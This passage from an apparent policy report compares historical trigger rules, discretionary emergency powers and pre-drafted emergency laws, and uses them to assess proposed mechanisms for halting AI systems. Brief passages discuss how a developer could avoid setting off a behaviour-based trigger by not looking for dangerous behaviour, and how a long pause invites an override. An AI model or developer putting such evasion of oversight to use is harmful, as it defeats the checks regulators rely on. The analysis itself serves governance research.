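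The drafters had expected a challenge and included a fallback under which Congress would vote on the cuts. Lawmakers used it to confirm $11.7 billion of cuts already made for 1986. Cuts that needed a vote were no longer automatic, so in 1987 Congress gave the calculation to the President's budget office. It also raised the limits and moved the target for a balanced budget to 1993.

| Fiscal year | Original limit ($bn) | Revised limit ($bn) | Actual deficit ($bn) |
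|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The government missed the limit every year. The trigger used a forecast made around the start of the fiscal year, and nothing happened if the deficit turned out larger. Officials could avoid cuts by assuming optimistic economic conditions or by moving payments from one year to another. The deficit also depended on things legislators didn't control, such as recessions. By autumn 1990, the law called for more than $80 billion of cuts in a single year. Congress replaced it with limits on the spending that legislators themselves approved. The deficits might have been even larger without the law, but it didn't produce the balanced budget it was meant to.

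Congress tried again in the Budget Control Act of 2011. A committee with equal numbers from both parties had to agree on at least $1.2 trillion of savings over ten years. If it failed, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013. The cuts were deliberately crude, so that both parties would prefer almost any compromise.

The committee failed to reach an agreement despite the threat of automatic cuts. Congress postponed the cuts by two months, and on 1 March 2013 President Obama ordered $85.3 billion in cuts for that year. Most defence programmes covered by the order lost 7.8% of their funding, comparable domestic programmes lost 5%, and Medicare payments fell by 2%. The cuts took effect because cancelling them required the parties to agree on a replacement.

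Congress later eased some of the cuts. When a shortage of air traffic controllers began delaying flights in April, it took Congress less than a week to pass a law letting the aviation agency move money to keep controllers at work. Many other programmes got no such help. From December 2013, a series of budget agreements eased the limits on defence and domestic spending, though Congress kept extending the Medicare reduction.

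### Medicare's payment formula

In 1997, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, adopted the Sustainable Growth Rate formula for doctors' fees. The formula set a target, linked to economic growth, for total spending on doctors' services. If spending rose above the target, the formula reduced the fee for every service.

In 2002, Medicare's formula for doctors' fees cut them by about 5%. From 2003, Congress overrode every further cut, passing 17 temporary measures before it repealed the formula in April 2015. Doctors warned that they would stop accepting Medicare patients, and neither party wanted to be responsible for that.

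The overrides made the next cut harder to accept. Most of the later overrides suspended a cut without cancelling it, so when they expired, fees were due to fall to the level they would have reached if Congress had never intervened. For example, if the formula cuts a $100 fee by 5% a year for three years and Congress suspends the first two cuts, all three take effect in the third year and the fee falls to $100 × 0.95³, or about $86. Medicare's scheduled cut grew in this way from about 4% in 2003 to 27% in 2012.

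Congress also could not easily abandon the formula, because official forecasts included the scheduled cuts and repeal therefore counted as new spending. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the 2015 repeal law would add $141 billion to deficits by 2025. A temporary override had a much lower official cost, even when everyone expected another to follow.

The formula also gave individual doctors little incentive to limit spending. The commission that advises Congress on Medicare recommended repealing it in 2011, partly because it cut every doctor's fees equally. A doctor who ordered fewer unnecessary tests would lose all the income from them but have almost no effect on total spending. Doctors couldn't individually prevent the automatic cut, and they had good reason to unite against it. The formula is also an example of time inconsistency, because Congress wanted the savings when it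 wrote the rule but not when doctors' fees were about to fall.

### State abortion trigger laws

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion, which prevented states from enforcing most bans. Thirteen states later passed laws that would prohibit most abortions if the Court overturned that decision. South Dakota enacted its law in 2005, and several other states enacted theirs in 2019 or later. On 24 June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the Court overruled *Roe* and returned authority over abortion to the states.

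A single public event therefore triggered all thirteen laws, and nobody had to measure anything. But the states had chosen different procedures to follow after it.

| State | Step required after the ruling | When the ban took effect |
|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | None | 24 June |
| Missouri | An opinion from the attorney general, or another official declaration | 24 June |
| Mississippi | A published finding by the attorney general, then ten days | 7 July |
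| Texas | Thirty days after the Court's judgment | 25 August |
| North Dakota | Certification by the attorney general, then thirty days | Blocked in court |

The Texas date depended on the difference between the Supreme Court's opinion, which explains its decision, and its formal judgment, which it issues some weeks later. The judgment came on 26 July. North Dakota's attorney general certified the state's ban in June, soon after the opinion, but a state judge ruled in July that this was premature because the law referred to the judgment. The attorney general certified the ban again, and the judge then blocked it on constitutional grounds before it could take effect.

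In Louisiana, clinics argued that three overlapping trigger laws left it unclear what was illegal and when it had become illegal. State courts suspended and restored enforcement several times that summer. Courts elsewhere considered whether bans violated state constitutions, a question the Supreme Court's decision hadn't settled.

Even the trigger would have been less clear if Chief Justice Roberts's view had prevailed. He wanted to uphold the Mississippi law at issue, which banned most abortions after 15 weeks, without completely overruling *Roe*. Officials in several states would then have had to decide whether the ruling had changed enough for their trigger laws to take effect.

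The laws' medical provisions also caused disputes once doctors had to follow them. In Idaho and Tennessee, a doctor who performed an abortion to save a patient's life could originally be charged with a crime and had to prove the justification as a defence. In 2023, both legislatures turned these defences into exceptions to the bans and specified that the bans did not cover treatment for ectopic pregnancies, which develop outside the womb and can't survive. Lawmakers could have settled these questions while the laws were dormant, but they were under much less pressure to do so then.

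### Why some triggers worked better

Clear data help explain how quickly a rule takes effect, but they are less useful for explaining whether it lasts. Rules tied to the S&P 500 and the *Dobbs* ruling could take effect quickly because both triggers were public and hard to dispute, while the pandemic bonds had to wait for death counts and growth calculations. China's stock index was just as clear as the American one, and officials could calculate the Medicare cut precisely, but those rules failed because people didn't want the measures that followed. Gramm-Rudman-Hollings had a different weakness, because the government it was meant to restrain also made the forecasts it relied on.

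Short measures are easier to keep in place because opponents have little time to organise. A 15-minute trading halt is over before they can. A mistaken halt also does little damage, so by the earlier false-alarm rule, an exchange can justify one on fairly weak evidence. Medicare's cuts had no end date, so doctors had reason to keep fighting them and Congress had time to respond.

Only the American exchanges regularly rehearsed their rule, and they found faults that would otherwise have appeared in a crisis. State officials could have worked through a hypothetical Supreme Court decision on paper, and they would probably have noticed that the Court issues its opinion and its judgment on different days.

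The people a rule burdens matter most when they can influence it. Investors could refuse to buy the pandemic bonds, so they influenced the trigger before it was set. Doctors couldn't stop the Medicare formula from producing a cut, but they could persuade Congress to suspend the cut. Airline passengers got relief from the 2013 federal spending cuts much faster than people who relied on less visible services. In most states with abortion trigger laws, the legislature still supported a ban when it took effect, so opponents went to court instead.

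The five cases differ in too many ways to show how much each feature contributed, but they suggest that a brief, rehearsed halt to an AI system would be much easier to sustain than an open-ended pause on a large company's main product. A long pause would give the company a strong reason to seek an override and enough time to get one, especially if legislators could grant it without agreeing on anything else.

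## The historical record of powers that someone must activate

When a rule takes effect only if officials activate it, they can stop it by doing nothing. Congress, by contrast, had to pass a law each time it wanted to stop Medicare's automatic cuts. Officials in asylum, public health, banking and EU budget policy have all held powers that they had to choose to activate, and they have often used them late or not at all.

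| Power | Who had to act | Legal condition | Arguably met | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU temporary protection | The Commission proposes and national ministers vote | A "mass influx" of displaced people | 2015 | First used on 4 March 2022, for Ukraine |
| WHO emergency, Ebola | WHO's Director-General | An extraordinary event that endangers other countries and may need a joint response | Late March 2014 | Declared on 8 August 2014 |
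| WHO emergency, Covid-19 | The same | The same | 22 January 2020 | Declared on 30 January 2020 |
| Swiss bank resolution | The financial regulator | Concern that a bank is insolvent or seriously short of cash | Mid-March 2023 at the latest | Passed over on 19 March 2023 |
| US orderly liquidation | The Treasury Secretary and two agencies | A failing financial company threatens the stability of the system | Never clearly | Never used |
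| EU deficit procedure | National ministers, on the Commission's recommendation | Too little action against an excessive deficit | November 2003 | Suspended on 25 November 2003 |

### Temporary protection in the EU

When the Kosovo war drove people into western Europe in 1999, each country improvised its own form of protection. *Study on the Temporary Protection Directive* (Beirens, Maas and colleagues, 2016), a review for the European Commission, describes the result as uncoordinated, with refugees drawn towards the most generous states. The EU adopted a common rule, the Temporary Protection Directive, in July 2001. Officials normally examine asylum claims one at a time, but the directive lets the EU protect a whole group at once. Everyone in the group gets a residence permit, permission to work, help with housing, basic medical care and schooling for children.

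Only the Commission can propose activating the directive. A member state can ask it to, and the Commission must examine the request but doesn't have to agree. National ministers, meeting as the Council, then decide by qualified majority. Under current voting rules, this usually means at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

The condition is a "mass influx", which the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2001/55/EC* (2001) defines as the arrival of "a large number of displaced persons" from a specific country or area. It sets no minimum number. Ministers must also assess whether temporary protection is advisable, so they could agree that a mass influx was happening and still lawfully decline to act.

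The drafters chose a broad definition so that the directive could cover both sudden surges and slow, persistent increases. Beirens and colleagues considered this flexibility a strength but found that it made agreement very difficult. Governments could disagree about how many people had to arrive, how many countries had to be affected, and whether asylum systems had to be failing already.

Italy and Malta asked for the Temporary Protection Directive to be activated in 2011, after uprisings in Tunisia and Libya. By 21 September, 55,298 people had reached the Italian island of Lampedusa by sea. Abrisketa Uriarte (2023), in *The Activation of the Temporary Protection Directive 2001/55/EC for Ukrainian Refugees*, reports that the Council rejected the request because the conditions were not met, while Beirens and colleagues report that the Commission never made a proposal. Both could be true, since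 ministers can reject an idea in discussion without a formal proposal.

The case for activation was much stronger in 2015. About a million people reached Europe by sea that year, and monthly arrivals rose from around 5,500 in January to more than 221,000 in October. Beirens and colleagues found no clear-cut case for using the directive between 2001 and 2014, but they concluded that some countries certainly experienced a mass influx in 2015.

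Ministers instead voted that September to relocate asylum seekers from Italy and Greece, 40,000 under one decision and 120,000 under another. Two years later, governments had relocated just over 27,000, according to Euronews' *Hungary fumes over ECJ migrant ruling* (2017). Slovakia and Hungary challenged the larger scheme in court, and Slovakia argued that the EU should have used the directive. The Council replied that Greece and Italy had no room left and needed people to move elsewhere, whereas people receive temporary protection in the country where they already are. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2017) noted that nobody had contradicted this argument and treated the choice between the two kinds of protection as essentially political.

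This is a serious defence of the decision, but ministers could have made the directive fit better. The directive has its own system for moving people between countries, which requires the consent of both the person and the receiving state. In 2022, governments agreed not to apply the article that obliges a state to take back people who move on to another EU country. They could have tried something similar in 2015, although the countries where most refugees wanted to live would probably have objected.

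It is hard to say how much harm the refusal did. More than 4,000 people died in 2015 while trying to reach Europe, according to UNHCR figures cited in Ineli Ciger's *Reasons for the Activation of the Temporary Protection Directive in 2022* (2022). AfricLaw's *Why has the EU's Temporary Protection Directive not been applied* (2016) asked how many had died because the Commission had not acted. Activation could have opened safer routes, since the directive requires states to help the people they admit get visas, but each state would still have decided how many to admit. Küçük (2023), in *Temporary Protection Directive*, also points out that the directive gives weaker rights than refugee status does. The legal scholar Steve Peers had welcomed its disuse for that reason. A Syrian who received full refugee status in Germany might have been worse off with temporary protection.

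### Why ministers acted in 2022

In September 2020, the Commission proposed repealing the directive because it no longer matched member states' needs. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, before the EU had agreed on a replacement. Interior ministers backed activation three days later, the Commission proposed it on 2 March, and the Council approved it unanimously on 4 March.

Ineli Ciger had spent years explaining why the directive went unused, and had settled on six reasons:

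1. Nobody had defined a mass influx precisely.
2. The procedure was slow and complicated.
3. A crisis that affected only a few countries would not produce a majority.
4. Governments feared that protection would attract more migrants.
5. Some governments thought the rights were too generous.
6. Many believed that national asylum systems could cope.

The events of 2022 undermined most of this list. The definition and the procedure had not changed, and almost all the refugees entered through four countries, yet the vote took place two days after the proposal. Ineli Ciger concluded that the six reasons amounted to a lack of political will, and that Europe had treated Ukrainians better partly because they were white, Christian and European.

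The 2022 influx was much larger than the one in 2015, however. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision establishing the existence of a mass influx* (2022) reported more than 650,000 arrivals by 1 March, about three times as many in a week as in the busiest month of 2015. It forecast between 2.5 million and 6.5 million. Numbers like these would meet almost any definition of a mass influx, so they don't show that the vague wording was harmless in 2011 or 2015. Officials who don't want to act can use a vague condition as an excuse, even though it wouldn't stop them if they did want to.

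Gluns and Wessels (2017), in *Waste of paper or useful tool?*, explain the refusal in 2015 in less moral terms. They argue that activation would have brought the affected countries very little, while an agreement in the Council would have been difficult to reach. Even Germany, which admitted some of the largest numbers, didn't try to activate the directive. By 2022, the benefits had grown. Agence Europe's *Ukrainian refugees, EU could activate 2001 directive on immediate temporary protection* noted that Ukrainians could enter without a visa but stay for only 90 days. Governments therefore soon needed either a new status for them or a way to process an enormous number of asylum claims.

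The EU also had an alternative to activation in the earlier crisis. In 2016, it made a deal with Turkey to stop people from crossing to Greece. Westlund and Chernenko (2026), in *Why the Temporary Protection Directive was Activated*, observe that no country between Ukraine and the EU could have played Turkey's role. They also argue that the Commission and the Council justified activation mainly by solidarity with Ukraine and hardly mentioned refugees' rights. These explanations are compatible. Governments had more to gain from acting in 2022 and felt closer to the people they were protecting.

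The Turkish deal shows a weakness in the trigger, which depends on how many people arrive. The governments that decide on activation also control the borders, so they can keep that number down. In December 2025, the Commission said that the conditions were not met for people from Gaza. Eunews (2025) objected that there were no arrivals because Palestinians could not leave. Developers could similarly avoid setting off a trigger based on dangerous behaviour if they are free not to look for that behaviour.

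Ending the protection has been difficult too. The directive allows an initial year, two automatic six-month extensions and a further extension of "up to one year", which Küçük and others read as a maximum of three years. The Council has since renewed the protection repeatedly. In July 2026, the Council extended it until 4 March 2028, six years after activation, according to the Ministry of Social Policy of Ukraine's *The European Union Extends Temporary Protection for Ukrainians Until March 2028* (2026). About 4.38 million people had temporary protection at the end of May 2026, according to EEAS's *EU countries agree to extend temporary protection for those fleeing Ukraine*.

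### WHO's emergency declarations

Under the International Health Regulations, WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern. The event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through the spread of disease and potentially require a coordinated international response. The Director-General must consult a committee of experts but makes the final decision. A declaration lets WHO issue temporary recommendations on matters such as travel, but countries don't have to follow them.

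WHO announced Guinea's Ebola outbreak on 23 March 2014, and by the end of that month laboratories had confirmed cases in neighbouring Liberia. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, first convened the committee on 6 August and declared an emergency on 8 August, four and a half months after the announcement. By then, countries had reported more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000 people.

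Internal documents that the Associated Press published in 2015 showed that WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June. They worried that it would anger the affected governments, damage their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. Critics had also accused WHO of overreacting in 2009, when it quickly declared an emergency over a new influenza strain that turned out milder than feared. An independent panel that reviewed the Ebola response found the delay unjustifiable.

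Nobody can say how many deaths an earlier declaration would have prevented, because it would not have supplied doctors or hospital beds. But the cost of an effective response rose about a hundredfold over four months of waiting, according to the WHO estimates mentioned earlier with the pandemic bonds.

The delay over Covid-19 was much shorter. WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but was divided, and several members thought it was too early for an all-or-nothing declaration. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency on 30 January. In the week between the meeting and the declaration, confirmed cases rose from about 580 to about 7,800, partly because China was testing more people.

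A later review, led by former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. But it was more critical of what followed, because most governments spent February waiting to see what would happen. Their inaction probably mattered more than the eight-day delay in issuing the warning.

Both the Ebola panel and the Covid-19 committee suggested an intermediate level of alert, which WHO could use before it was ready to declare a full emergency. The amendments that countries adopted in June 2024 instead added a higher level, called a "pandemic emergency". It applies when a communicable disease is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and seriously disrupt societies. The new level may help to mobilise governments once a disease is clearly dangerous, but an official who has doubtful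 evidence in the first weeks must still choose between a full emergency and no formal alert.

### Bank resolution plans

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments required large banks to plan for their own failure. The main tool in these plans is a bail-in, in which the authorities wipe out the shareholders and convert certain bonds into new shares. This way, bondholders provide the capital that taxpayers provided in 2008.

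Switzerland had a plan for restructuring Credit Suisse in a crisis. Clients withdrew more than CHF 110 billion in the last quarter of 2022, and the bank fell below some of its liquidity requirements. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, could have ordered a restructuring once it had good reason to think the bank was insolvent or seriously short of cash. On 15 March 2023, FINMA and the central bank instead announced that Credit Suisse met the requirements for a bank of its importance. Four days later, the government presented a deal for UBS, a rival bank, to take over Credit Suisse for CHF 3 billion.

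FINMA had a bail-in ready that weekend. Its leaders and the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that using it would have been legal but might have set off an international financial crisis. Silicon Valley Bank had failed in the United States nine days earlier, and investors were nervous. Nobody had tried a bail-in on a bank of this size and reach, while a takeover by a healthy bank could reassure customers before Monday morning.

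The authorities had to improvise much of the takeover. The government used emergency decrees to deny shareholders a vote and to allow up to CHF 200 billion of extra central bank loans, half of them with a federal guarantee. It also promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses. FINMA wrote off about CHF 16 billion of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, although shareholders still received something. In October 2025, a Swiss court ruled that write-off unlawful, and FINMA appealed.

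The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, reviewed the case in October 2023. It concluded that the international framework was sound and had given the Swiss a workable alternative to the takeover they preferred. It also found problems that would have made a bail-in harder, including uncertainty about how US securities law applied to the converted bonds and the lack of an established public source of emergency loans. The Swiss government had decided in March 2022 to create such a source, but the law was not ready a year later.

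The Board had written the framework it was judging, and the Swiss authorities were defending their own decision. Since the authorities never carried out the bail-in, neither side can prove its case. The takeover prevented a wider panic, and the public guarantees had cost taxpayers nothing when UBS gave them up in August 2023. But Switzerland now has a single giant bank, with a balance sheet roughly twice the size of the Swiss economy and no domestic rival large enough to rescue it. Investors have also learned that the authorities may set aside a resolution plan when it is needed.

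The United States created its own power, orderly liquidation authority, in 2010. Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) must normally recommend using it on a company. The Treasury Secretary then decides, after consulting the President, whether the company is failing, whether ordinary bankruptcy would endanger the financial system and whether a private rescue is available. If the company objects, a federal court has 24 hours to rule, and the government wins if the court misses the deadline.

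The authority has never been used, but this is weak evidence of reluctance. It doesn't cover insured banks, which the FDIC already has other powers to close, so it was not available for Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's parent company could go through ordinary bankruptcy. During the same weekend, the two boards and the Treasury Secretary all agreed to use a different emergency power to protect the bank's uninsured depositors, which also requires two-thirds of each board and consultation with the President. A procedure with several vetoes can therefore work within days if everyone involved wants the result.

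### France, Germany and the deficit rules

EU countries are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. In the 1990s, Germany wanted nearly automatic penalties for countries that broke this rule, but other governments insisted that ministers should decide. By 2003, both Germany and France had excessive deficits, and the Council had told them to correct these by the end of 2004.

In November 2003, the Commission concluded that neither France nor Germany was doing enough. It was willing to give them an extra year, but recommended that the Council order deeper cuts, which would have brought both countries a step closer to fines. The Council needed two-thirds of the weighted votes. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's, and the recommendations failed.

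On 25 November, ministers adopted conclusions that put the procedures against France and Germany on hold and accepted new promises from both governments. The Commission had wanted France to reduce its underlying deficit by 1% of GDP in 2004 and Germany by 0.8%. The ministers accepted about 0.8% for France and 0.6% for Germany. The immediate difference was small, but other countries had already made painful cuts to comply, and they now saw that the largest members could avoid the same pressure.

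The Commission took the Council to court. In July 2004, the Court of Justice ruled that it could not annul the failed vote, because the vote was not a decision. The rules allowed the procedure to stop if there was no majority for the next step. But the Court did annul the Council's conclusions, because the Council had replaced the procedure set out in the rules with one of its own and had changed its earlier recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission.

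The economic argument for leniency was reasonable, since Germany's economy was stagnating and deep cuts might have made the slump worse. Romano Prodi, the Commission's president, had called the pact "stupid" a year earlier for being so rigid, and in 2005 governments amended it to take more account of economic conditions. But the ministers who found the rule unsuitable in 2003 included the two whose governments it threatened, so their judgement is hard to trust even if it was correct.

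After the euro crisis, the EU reversed the voting rule for some penalties. Since 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. Two large countries can no longer stop a fine by withholding their support. The change also made the Commission's willingness to act more important. In 2016, it recommended fines of zero for Spain and Portugal, and the Council agreed.

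### When is a refusal justified?

Officials sometimes know things that a rule's drafters could not have known. Between October 2018 and June 2019, WHO's committee advised three times against declaring an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Members feared that a declaration would lead other countries to close their borders, which would hurt the response more than the declaration would help it. WHO declared an emergency in July 2019, after the disease reached the large city of Goma. With automatic triggers, WHO could not have weighed the risk of border closures, and Switzerland would have had to attempt an untested bail-in during a banking panic.

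One way to judge a claim that a prepared rule does not fit is to look at what officials did instead. The Swiss takeover worked within days, which supports the authorities' account, although it created new risks. The EU's relocation scheme moved about a sixth of the people it was meant to, so it was a poor substitute for the directive. In the spring of 2014, WHO sent experts to West Africa but had no substitute for the international attention that a declaration would have brought.

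Ministers took only two days to approve temporary protection for Ukrainians, and American regulators took only a weekend to protect depositors, so complicated procedures can't explain most of the delay in the other cases. The officials' own incentives probably explain more of it. WHO's leaders would have faced angry governments after a false alarm, while people in West Africa would suffer most from a missed danger, so the leaders had reason to wait for stronger evidence than the public would want.

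Additional vetoes make inaction even more likely. If three bodies must all approve, and each independently has an 80% chance of approving, all three will approve only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%). Officials who talk to each other are more likely to reach the same decision, so the real figure would usually be higher, but it can't exceed 80%.

These cases can't show how often officials are wrong to refuse to use a power, because people study unused powers mainly when something has gone badly. The cases do show that officials can easily refuse without explaining why. The EU's directive doesn't specify what the Commission must do after examining a member state's request, and the proposed powers to halt AI models would likewise leave an official free to do nothing.

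Beirens and colleagues suggested separating the assessment of the facts from the decision about how to respond. The EU's asylum agency would have to check arrivals and the pressure on national systems against a list of indicators, and the Commission and the Council would then decide. Officials could still conclude that temporary protection was the wrong response, but they would find it harder to deny that a mass influx was under way.

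## The historical record of draft laws kept ready

A shelf draft is not yet law, so a government that wants to use one must win a vote during an emergency. However, the government can adapt the text to the emergency it faces, which nobody could do with the fixed conditions of the pandemic bonds. The three laws compared below all drew on earlier preparation, but only the British government had a draft bill ready.

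| | Emergency Banking Act, US, 1933 | Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, US, 2008 | Coronavirus Act, UK, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared beforehand | A draft proclamation and an older law to copy | A memo listing options | A draft bill for an influenza pandemic |
| Time from proposal to law | One day | 13 days | Six days |
| What survived | Most of it | The memo's main option, which the Treasury then dropped | Mainly measures to help public services cope |
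| What the government relied on most | Emergency currency and an improvised guarantee | Capital for banks | Lockdown rules under a 1984 law |

### The Emergency Banking Act of 1933

Americans had been rushing to withdraw cash for weeks when Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March 1933. By that evening, every state had closed or restricted its banks. Advisers had urged the outgoing president, Herbert Hoover, to close all the country's banks, but according to Financial History (2023), he refused to act without Roosevelt's public endorsement, which Roosevelt would not give.

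Hoover's officials had already drafted a proclamation closing the banks, and Roosevelt issued one on his second day in office. His Treasury Secretary, William Woodin, asked his predecessor, Ogden Mills, to stay on and help write a law to reopen the banks. Congress received the bill on 9 March. The House debated it for 40 minutes and approved it by voice vote, although hardly any members had seen a copy. The Senate passed it by 73 votes to 7, and Roosevelt signed it that evening.

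The Act approved the closure, gave the president control over banking during the emergency, and let the government take charge of weak banks or invest in them. It also let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issue extra currency backed by ordinary bank assets instead of gold. The drafters modelled this provision on a 1908 law that had gone unused until the Treasury used it to prevent a panic at the outbreak of the First World War. Congress's haste is easier to defend because this kind of measure had already worked once.

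The banks began to reopen on 13 March, and people queued to put their money back. Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, calculates that the public had taken out $1.78 billion in the four weeks to 8 March and returned two-thirds of it by the end of the month. When the stock market reopened on 15 March, the Dow rose by 15.34%. To check whether this could have been an ordinary fluctuation, Silber estimated how much the index would typically have moved over the eight trading days since the previous session, given a daily standard deviation of 2.48%:

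**2.48% × √8 ≈ 7%**

The actual rise was about twice as large, and a movement of that size would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

Silber argues that the Act worked because it led people to believe that the government stood behind every deposit in a reopened bank, though its text did not promise this. A regional Federal Reserve bank could still refuse to lend against assets it thought too risky, and the directors in New York were worried about losses. On 11 March, Roosevelt assured them by telegram that he would ask Congress to cover any losses on these emergency loans. He had to improvise this guarantee to make the central bank willing to use the legal power that the drafters had prepared.

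Other economic historians give the Act less credit. Barrie Wigmore pointed out that officials had no clear standards for deciding which banks should reopen, and nobody could have examined thousands of banks in a week. He and Peter Temin attributed the economic recovery to Roosevelt's later devaluation of the dollar. That may explain the recovery, but most of the deposits came back before the devaluation policy was clear. The Act's effect is harder to separate from the effects of the week-long closure and Roosevelt's radio address of 12 March, in which he told people their money would be safer in a reopened bank than under a mattress. Even with the Act, 4,215 banks holding nearly $4 billion of deposits were still closed a month later.

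### The "Break the Glass" memo

In February 2008, as American banks were losing money on mortgages, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked his staff to work with the Federal Reserve on possible responses to a wider crisis. Their ideas became a memo called the "Break the Glass" Bank Recapitalization Plan, according to Brookings (2018). In April, Paulson and the two advisers who had written it, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, took the plan to Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. Bank Director's *Break the Glass* compares the plan to a fire alarm behind glass, for use only in an emergency.

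The memo's main proposal was for the Treasury to buy up to $500 billion of mortgage-related assets that banks were struggling to sell. Other options included insuring those assets, refinancing individual mortgages through a government agency, and buying shares in the banks. Treasury officials did not ask Congress for these powers that spring. They expected to be refused and feared the request would frighten investors.

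After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, the Treasury sent Congress a bill of about three pages. The bill would have let the Treasury spend $700 billion on mortgage-related assets and barred any court or agency from reviewing the Secretary's decisions. Although the Treasury had spent five months preparing the policy, it had not drafted a bill that Congress was likely to accept.

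Lawmakers expanded the bill to more than 100 pages. They required the money to be released in stages, restored court review, and created a special inspector general and an oversight panel. The House still rejected it on 29 September, by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 fell by almost 9% that day. The Senate then added tax breaks and a higher limit on deposit insurance, and the bill became law on 3 October. The negotiations before the first vote had already improved the safeguards, and the rejection mainly led to concessions to win votes.

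Eleven days later, the Treasury announced that it would put $250 billion of capital directly into banks. The Act allowed this because it let the Secretary, after consulting Bernanke, buy almost any financial instrument if the purchase was necessary for financial stability. Davis Polk's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008), a law firm's note to its clients, called this "extraordinary discretion". In November, Paulson abandoned the plan to buy mortgage assets, which had been the reason for the request. Brookings reports that the Treasury eventually invested in nearly 700 lenders.

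The memo's preferred option therefore lasted less than six weeks after the Act passed, while one of its alternatives became the main policy. Comparing several options in advance probably helped the Treasury change course quickly. Swagel (2009) gives another example of an old idea that proved useful. The Obama administration's March 2009 plan to prevent foreclosures refined one that the Treasury had developed in October 2007, under President Bush.

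The same discretion let the government use the money for purposes Congress had not agreed to. In December 2008, a bill to rescue American carmakers failed in the Senate. Eight days later, President Bush announced that General Motors and Chrysler would get loans from the fund for banks. The loans may have prevented a damaging collapse, but the emergency law's broad wording had allowed the president to get around the carmaker bill's defeat.

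### The Coronavirus Act 2020

The British draft began with Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal, involving more than 950 people, of the response to a severe influenza pandemic. One lesson was that the government should prepare emergency legislation. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020) reproduces the contents pages of the draft as it stood on 21 January 2020, ten days before the country confirmed its first Covid-19 cases. The draft's 22 clauses and 7 schedules would have let retired nurses return to work, relaxed the rules on social care and mental health treatment, simplified the registration of deaths, and allowed ministers to close schools.

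Ministers started planning an emergency law on 5 February. They introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March, Parliament passed it in three sitting days, and it became law on 25 March. A minister later told Parliament that the influenza draft could be "rapidly tailored" into the new Act, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2020). The changes were extensive. The finished Act had 102 sections and 29 schedules, and even if every clause of the January draft became its own section, nearly four-fifths of the sections were new.

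Some of the additions mattered more than the prepared text. The draft had no equivalent of the power the Treasury used to set up the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of people who couldn't work. It did devote several schedules to mental health and mental capacity law, but ministers never brought the resulting mental health changes into force in England.

The draft also lacked a power to keep people at home. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* reports that the finished Act did not contain a specific lockdown power either, although Parliament was still considering the bill when Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the first lockdown on 23 March. In England, ministers imposed the lockdown three days later through regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Parliament had added the relevant powers to that Act in 2008, partly in response to the SARS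 outbreak of 2003. They covered infectious diseases in general, so ministers could use them against a virus nobody had foreseen.

Regulations under the 1984 Act became the government's main legal tool during the pandemic. *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK* (Moosavian, Walker and Blick, 2021) reports that by mid-November 2020 the government had made 294 sets of pandemic regulations, only 17 of them under the Coronavirus Act.

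In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024), the chair, Heather Hallett, concluded that "the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic". Planning for influenza explains only part of the gap in the draft. The Cygnus exercise was not designed to work out how to prevent a disease from spreading widely, and most of the draft's clauses would have helped hospitals, care services and registrars cope with an outbreak that was already out of control. The plan would have lacked a lockdown even if the virus had been a severe influenza, because the drafters had also settled on a single strategy.

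The preparation did save time. Clara Swinson, a senior health official, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that work on the influenza draft had been key to passing the bill before the expected peak. But officials had assumed they would not need the law until the end of March. The inquiry found that they had underestimated how early the country would need restrictions, so the government finished the bill in a hurry even though it had started with a draft.

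### Does a ready text escape scrutiny?

Critics of shelf drafts worry that frightened legislators will pass whatever officials give them. The 1933 vote is an extreme case. British MPs had little more time to consider their bill, although its critics persuaded ministers to accept a vote every six months on whether to keep the Act's temporary powers. MPs could only accept or reject these powers as a whole, and the House of Lords had no vote.

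Haste also led to errors. The Coronavirus Act gave police and health officials powers over people who might be infectious that were not in the January draft. Prosecutors reviewed the first 44 cases charged under these powers and found that all 44 had been charged wrongly. Because the trouble came from late additions, this case favours preparing laws in advance.

Presidential emergency action documents are a more disturbing example, because no legislature has to approve them. American officials have kept these drafts since the 1950s, when they were planning for nuclear war. They include orders and proclamations that a president could sign as soon as a particular emergency began. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that 56 were in effect in 2017. Nobody has declassified or leaked any, and there is no evidence that the relevant committees of Congress have seen them. Earlier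 versions authorised the detention of "dangerous persons", news censorship and the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court.

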